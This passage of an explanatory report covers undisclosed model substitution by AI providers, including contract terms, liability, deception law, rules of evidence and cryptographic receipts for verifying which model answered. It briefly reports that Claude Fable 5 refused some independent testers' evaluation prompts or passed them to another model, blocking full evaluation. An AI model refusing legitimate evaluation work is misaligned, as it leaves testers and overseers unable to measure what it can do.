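Light retraining changes each of a model's weights only slightly, so a model derived from the original will usually have a similarity score close to 1. Two models that different companies trained from scratch will score close to 0. Rearranging the weights can keep this simple test from detecting the resemblance, but a contractor who did so would struggle to explain it as an accident.

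Comparing the models' weights doesn't work if the contractor trained a new model on the foreign model's answers. The new weights would look unrelated, although the new model could have picked up some of the foreign model's behaviour. The comparison also requires access to the weights. If the contractor hosts the model and doesn't share them, the department can look for a behavioural fingerprint or ask for access to the files, which it is most likely to get before it signs the contract.

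## Contracts, disclosure duties and liability

If a substituted model causes a bank to wrongly reject a mortgage application, the applicant's complaint is against the bank. The applicant has no contract with the model's provider and may never learn its name. The bank is unlikely to avoid liability by blaming the software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for wrong advice from its website's chatbot, rejecting the airline's argument that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot told people. Whether the bank can recover its losses from the provider depends mostly on their contract.

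A soldier hurt because of a bad plan has fewer options, since US service members generally can't sue the government for injuries that arise from their service. Courts also shield contractors from some claims over the design of military equipment if the government approved precise specifications and the equipment met them. It's unclear whether that defence covers AI models, but a provider that swapped the model would struggle to show that the replacement met the specifications.

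A contractor that knowingly bills the US government for a model it didn't deliver also risks a suit under the False Claims Act, which triples the damages. The Act lets insiders sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money. That could matter because a provider's engineers are often the only people who know which model is running.

### Terms worth negotiating

A customer can contract for a particular model or for a level of performance. gmagazine's *The line in the response object*, an opinion piece that first appeared on MarkTechPost, explains why the difference matters. In a sale of goods, US commercial law treats a description that forms part of the bargain as a warranty. But courts have generally treated hosted software as a service, so the customer's rights depend on the wording of the contract. Substituting another model is a breach if the contract specifies the model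 by name, but a customer who was promised "frontier quality" has to persuade a judge of what that means.

The piece contrasts this with Cursor's Router, a July 2026 product that picks a model for each programming request. Cursor tested the router by measuring user satisfaction. That's a reasonable way to build a router, but a customer who never notices a swap still hasn't received the model specified in the contract. A bank could protect itself by naming the version in the contract and adding a behavioural limit, such as the tolerance *ε* that Zhou and colleagues propose.

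| Term | What the bank needs |
|---|---|
| Named version | an exact snapshot and its precision, with a hash if the provider will supply one |
| Notice of change | warning of changes to weights, prompts, filters, routing and software, early enough to rerun tests |
| No silent fallback | an error or refusal if the named version can't answer |
| Records | a log of which model answered each request, kept as long as the loan file |
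| Audit rights | permission to test at any time, and access to the provider's logs after a failed test |
| Remedies | the cost of finding and reviewing affected decisions, and a right to leave |

Anthropic's published documentation promises never to change a snapshot's weights, which is a firmer commitment than OpenAI or Google offers. None of the three promises to freeze everything else that shapes an answer.

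Google warns customers before it moves an alias, and OpenAI publishes shutdown dates in advance. By default, Anthropic's API refuses a flagged request and Google Cloud typically returns an error for a retired model, which suits a lender better than switching to another model. None of these promises lets the customer check the weights. The bank's lawyers should copy any promise they rely on into the contract, since a provider can edit its documentation at any time.

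The terms a bank gets depend partly on its own code. OpenRouter lets customers choose which precisions they will accept, according to gmagazine, but by default it spreads requests across hosts with a preference for cheap ones. A bank that leaves the setting blank may get a quantized copy of the model without anyone breaking a promise.

### Remedies large enough to matter

Standard terms for cloud services commonly cap the provider's liability at about a year's fees. For the bank that spends $80 a month on a hosted model, the cap is $960. After the unannounced June change described earlier, a loan officer needed about 130 hours to review the affected applications. At $50 an hour, the review cost $6,500, not including any compensation for applicants.

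The cap also weakens deterrence. Substitution pays when the monthly saving exceeds *qL*, the chance of getting caught times the loss that follows. The reseller in the earlier example collected 2,340 yuan a month and saved 1,780 by serving a cheaper model. If it can lose at most a year's fees, or 28,080 yuan, cheating pays whenever

*q* < 1,780 / 28,080 ≈ 6.3 percent

A bank that reruns past applications every week would probably raise *q* well above that. If it never tested, it would need a much larger penalty to get the same effect, and it would have no way of knowing when to claim it.

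A mismatch is easier to detect than to prove, because a failed behavioural test can have innocent explanations. The contract can name a test in advance and require the provider to produce its serving logs if the service fails it twice. If the provider has no logs, the parties treat the mismatch as proved. An honest provider risks little by agreeing to this if it keeps decent records and the test rarely gives false alarms.

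None of these terms helps a buyer who cannot find the seller. In their audit of shadow APIs, Zhang and colleagues found a valid corporate registration for only one of the 17 services. They separate shadow services from documented channels by asking whether the seller publishes where it sends requests, names a legal entity, has written terms and issues corporate invoices. A buyer could ask the same questions before signing.

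### What developers have to disclose

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to businesses that build AI systems on their models, and to keep it up to date. The documentation must cover the model's capabilities and limits, the tasks it is meant for, its release date, its architecture and number of weights, the formats it accepts, its licence, and the data used to develop it. Developers of some open models are exempt.

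A bank that builds its own underwriting tool on a hosted model can ask for this documentation, but one that buys a finished tool has to rely on the tool's vendor. In either case, the bank gets a description of a model and cannot check that it matches the model processing its requests. The form that accompanies the EU's voluntary code of practice has an entry for evidence of a model's authenticity. It gives two examples, a hash for a downloadable model and a web address for a hosted service, but the address shows only where the bank sent its request.

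California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. Developers must publish a report when they release a new model of this kind or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report gives the release date, intended uses and restrictions. The largest developers must also summarize their assessment of catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons.

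SB 53 requires a large developer to justify changes to its safety framework, not changes to its models. Ristea and Mavroudis therefore slightly overstate the law when they describe it as requiring developers to disclose and justify any substantial modification. The law also doesn't define how much modification is substantial, so the developer makes the first judgment. A new system prompt that led to 200 more mortgage refusals probably wouldn't count as substantial.

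Neither law lets a deployer check the served model, but the reports are still useful for dating model changes. If the bank's weekly rerun shows a jump in refusals two days after the developer announced a modified model, the bank can ask whether it is now being served that model.

### When substitution is deceptive

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose claims are likely to mislead a reasonable customer, including a small business, about something that matters to the purchase. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. In August 2025 the FTC (2025) sued Air AI over claims about business growth, earnings and refunds, alleging that customers, many of them small business owners, lost as much as $250,000. The case shows that the FTC will treat sales claims about an AI product like any other sales claim, though it didn't concern which model the company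 served.

A reseller that sold access to GPT-5 but served a small open model would be an easy legal case, since the model's identity is most of what the customer is paying for. Zhang and colleagues use the term "deceptive model claim" for an endpoint that is sold as one model but whose answers match another, and they say the term doesn't establish intent. That definition fits the FTC's test fairly well. But a fingerprint is only probabilistic evidence, so the agency would also want the seller's own records, which it can demand if it can find the seller.

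Quantization is a harder case because whether a 4-bit copy misleads a buyer of "Llama 3 70B" depends on what buyers take the name to mean and what the host disclosed. gmagazine argues that a disclosure buried in documentation, combined with a default that works against the user, resembles what regulators call a dark pattern. That seems plausible for consumers using an app, but less so for a bank whose engineers routinely read API documentation. Fable's fallback would be hard to challenge on this ground because Anthropic discloses it and the response names the model that answered.

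Customers can't sue under the FTC Act, but many states have similar laws that their attorneys general or customers can enforce. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs is using Florida's law against OpenAI over what it calls misrepresentations about ChatGPT.

No court seems to have ruled on an undisclosed model swap. Two proposed class actions from June 2026 come closest. In one, users accuse Perplexity of selling fixed-term subscriptions and then, without notice, sharply cutting what they could access, according to Law360's *Perplexity AI Limits Research Tool's Functions, Users Claim*. In the other, subscribers say that Anthropic's Claude Max plans offered far less than the advertised five and twenty times the usage of a cheaper plan, according to Law360's *Anthropic Lied About Pricier Plans, Claude Max Users Say*. Both complaints concern how much service customers got, which they can measure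 themselves. A swapped model is much harder to notice, which may be why nobody has sued over one.

### Evidence from an unidentified model

In US federal court, a party offering evidence must first show that the evidence is what the party says it is. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9), the party can do this for a system's output by describing the system and showing that it produces an accurate result. Rules 902(13) and 902(14) let a qualified person certify some electronic records in writing, including copies checked by hash.

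gmagazine points out that all of this assumes somebody can name the system. It imagines a lawyer who files a brief with a made-up citation. The firm's logs show Fable 5, the provider's show that a classifier passed the request to Opus 4.8, and the court wants to know which model was responsible. The piece concludes that the chain of custody breaks at the router.

Authenticating an item requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is genuine. If a loan applicant offers a model's recommendation to show why the bank refused the loan, it is enough to prove that the document came from the bank's files. The applicant doesn't have to show that the recommendation was accurate, and will probably be arguing that it wasn't.

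The model's identity matters more when a party wants the court to believe the output. Suppose the bank defends itself by running 10,000 old applications through its hosted model and showing that race made no difference. The bank would have to show that it used the same model that made the original decisions and ran it the same way. Nora Foundation's *An Engineer’s Tour of the Federal Rules of Evidence* lists the system's identity, and proof that the version used is the validated one, among the things a court may ask about.

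A stricter proposal, Rule 707, would apply expert-witness standards to AI output offered without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) worried that an AI system's unreliability could be "buried in the program", where cross-examination can't expose it. Its revised draft would ordinarily require a party to bring an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though it allows other proof in exceptional cases. An expert would probably struggle to do this for a model nobody could identify.

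According to Proskauer, the committee decided in May 2026 not to advance the proposed rule for now, and its parent committee sent it back for more study in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) puts the earliest possible effective date more than three years away. According to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, officials are also "inching toward mothballing" the wider AI project. Courts will have to apply the existing rules for years, so a lender should keep records that would satisfy those rules.

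### A signed record with each answer

gmagazine proposes that every answer come with a signed statement of the model's name, a hash of its weights, its precision and a hash of the system prompt. A key protected by the hardware would make the signature. Three engineers have written more detailed designs as internet drafts, which anyone can submit and which aren't standards:

- Tsyrulnikov (2026), in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, describes a receipt signed by software inside a TEE.
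- Flores (2026), in *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register*, adapts the system that email providers use to detect forged senders.
- Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, links each answer to earlier signed records about the model's deployment, weights and training data.

| Field | Tsyrulnikov | Flores | Sharif |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signer | issuer's name | provider, its entry in a public register, and which key it used | deployment and key identifiers |
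| Model | name, version, hash of the model files | name | name, version, hash of the weights |
| Request | hash | hash | hash |
| Answer | hash | the signature covers the full text | hash |
| Time | when the answer was finished | when the provider signed | timestamp |
| Protection against reuse | unique receipt number, optional number from the customer | random number from the customer | unique number for each request |
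| Place in sequence | yes | no | yes |
| Hardware evidence | hash of the hardware report, and measurements of the software | none | in the separate deployment record |
| Other | format, policy version, running time, peak memory, security mode, optional hashing method | signature algorithm | none |

To check one of Sharif's records, the bank fetches the provider's public key, rebuilds the signed list of fields from the response, and verifies the signature. It then checks that the time is recent, the request number is new, and the hash of the weights matches a version it accepts. If the hash of the bank's own copy of the application differs from the one in the record, something altered the request on the way. Flores notes that the cause is often ordinary, such as a service adding its own instructions.

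None of the three per-answer records has a separate field for precision or the system prompt, though Sharif's draft puts the quantization method in a separate signed record. With Tsyrulnikov's receipts, the bank could work out the precision from the hash if it knew which file each hash belonged to. But the hash wouldn't show whether a hidden prompt had told the model to be stricter with self-employed applicants.

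Flores accepts that a provider can validly sign a record that names the wrong model. But the customer then holds a false statement that the provider can't disown, which would be useful in a contract claim or a deception case. A provider can also publish a promise to sign every answer, so that a missing signature is itself a warning.

Tsyrulnikov's receipts provide stronger evidence because they refer to the hardware's report, but the bank still has to verify that report separately. The current version covers only the CPU, so a receipt from a server with a protected GPU doesn't show whether the GPU's protection was on. The hardware report also usually dates from when the software started, so it doesn't show that a particular answer was computed at that moment.

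Sharif recommends changing the signing keys at least monthly and removing each old key from the public list after a further 30 days. The provider would then archive it. A lender that may have to defend a refusal two years later should save the key and the supporting records along with the answer, in case the provider's archive is gone by then.

### Auditors, buyers and government tests

An outside auditor can sign a confidentiality agreement, inspect logs that the provider won't show to customers, and spread the cost of the audit over many customers. But an auditor who tests through the ordinary API is as limited as any other user. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, on the DeepLearning.AI site, reports that several independent testers couldn't fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 when it came out in June 2026, because Fable refused some test prompts or the service passed them to Opus 4.8. On one test,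 ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100 percent.

Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, because the classifiers pass those tasks to Opus. The score reflects what customers get fairly well, but it is a poor measure of what Fable's weights can do. An audit report should therefore state what share of the answers came from each model. It should also disclose who paid for the audit, since a provider that chooses its own auditor can choose a lenient one.

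Large buyers can get evidence that others can't, because they can refuse to purchase without it. Making attestation a condition of sale shifts the burden of proof to the provider. A provider that reveals nothing then loses the contract, instead of getting the benefit of the doubt as it does when a bank tests from outside. A bank that spends $80 a month has no such leverage by itself, but a defence ministry does, and a group of banks that agreed on the same conditions might too. They could start with a modest list: a named snapshot, a log of the model behind each answer, and a sample hardware report if the provider offers one.

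The US government has begun testing models itself. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary process for developers to give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before wider release. In August the White House said it had finalised plans for voluntary cybersecurity assessments. PYMNTS's *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* notes that the administration hadn't published the metrics or said which results it would disclose.

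Under those terms, a bank would learn little from hearing that a model had been through the programme. PYMNTS suggests asking the vendor what the government found, whether a significant upgrade triggers another review, and whether the tested version is the one on sale. The last question matters especially when the test happens before release, because the developer may add filters or change the model afterwards. In addition, the tests measure hacking ability, which is almost irrelevant to assessing a mortgage.

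### Objections

Cost isn't a very convincing reason for providers to object to signatures alone, because hashing a loan application and signing the result takes a tiny fraction of the computing needed to answer it. Protecting the keys and hiring engineers costs more. Attested hardware also reduces throughput, which by the earlier estimate would add about $17 a month to the bank's bill. Mathematical proofs for every answer are still expensive enough that a buyer should reserve them for cases where nothing else will do.

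Trade secrets are a more serious concern. A hash doesn't reveal the weights, but a series of hashes shows competitors how often a provider updates its model. A hash of a short system prompt could reveal the prompt, because an outsider can hash likely wordings until one matches. The provider can prevent this by adding a secret random number to the prompt before hashing it and sharing the number only with an auditor. It could also give hashes to customers under a confidentiality agreement instead of publishing them.

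Verification requirements could also drive out small hosts. A register like the one Flores proposes would give some power to whoever decides which providers to list, and a two-person company can't easily afford a yearly audit. But some useful steps are nearly free, such as stating the precision and returning an error instead of substituting another model. Small hosts that serve open models have an advantage, since anyone can compute the expected hash. Several of them already sell attested inference.

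The strongest objection is that people will mistake proof of identity for proof of quality. Tsyrulnikov states that his receipts don't prove a model correct or certify compliance with any regulation, and Flores gives a similar warning about his seals. Busy loan officers won't read either draft, but a bank can reduce the risk by showing the approved purpose and the date of the last validation next to the signature, and by withholding the green tick if either is missing. If the bank skips the validation and its model treats Black applicants more harshly, as the models in Bowen and colleagues' experiment did, the signed records will prove which model the bank used.
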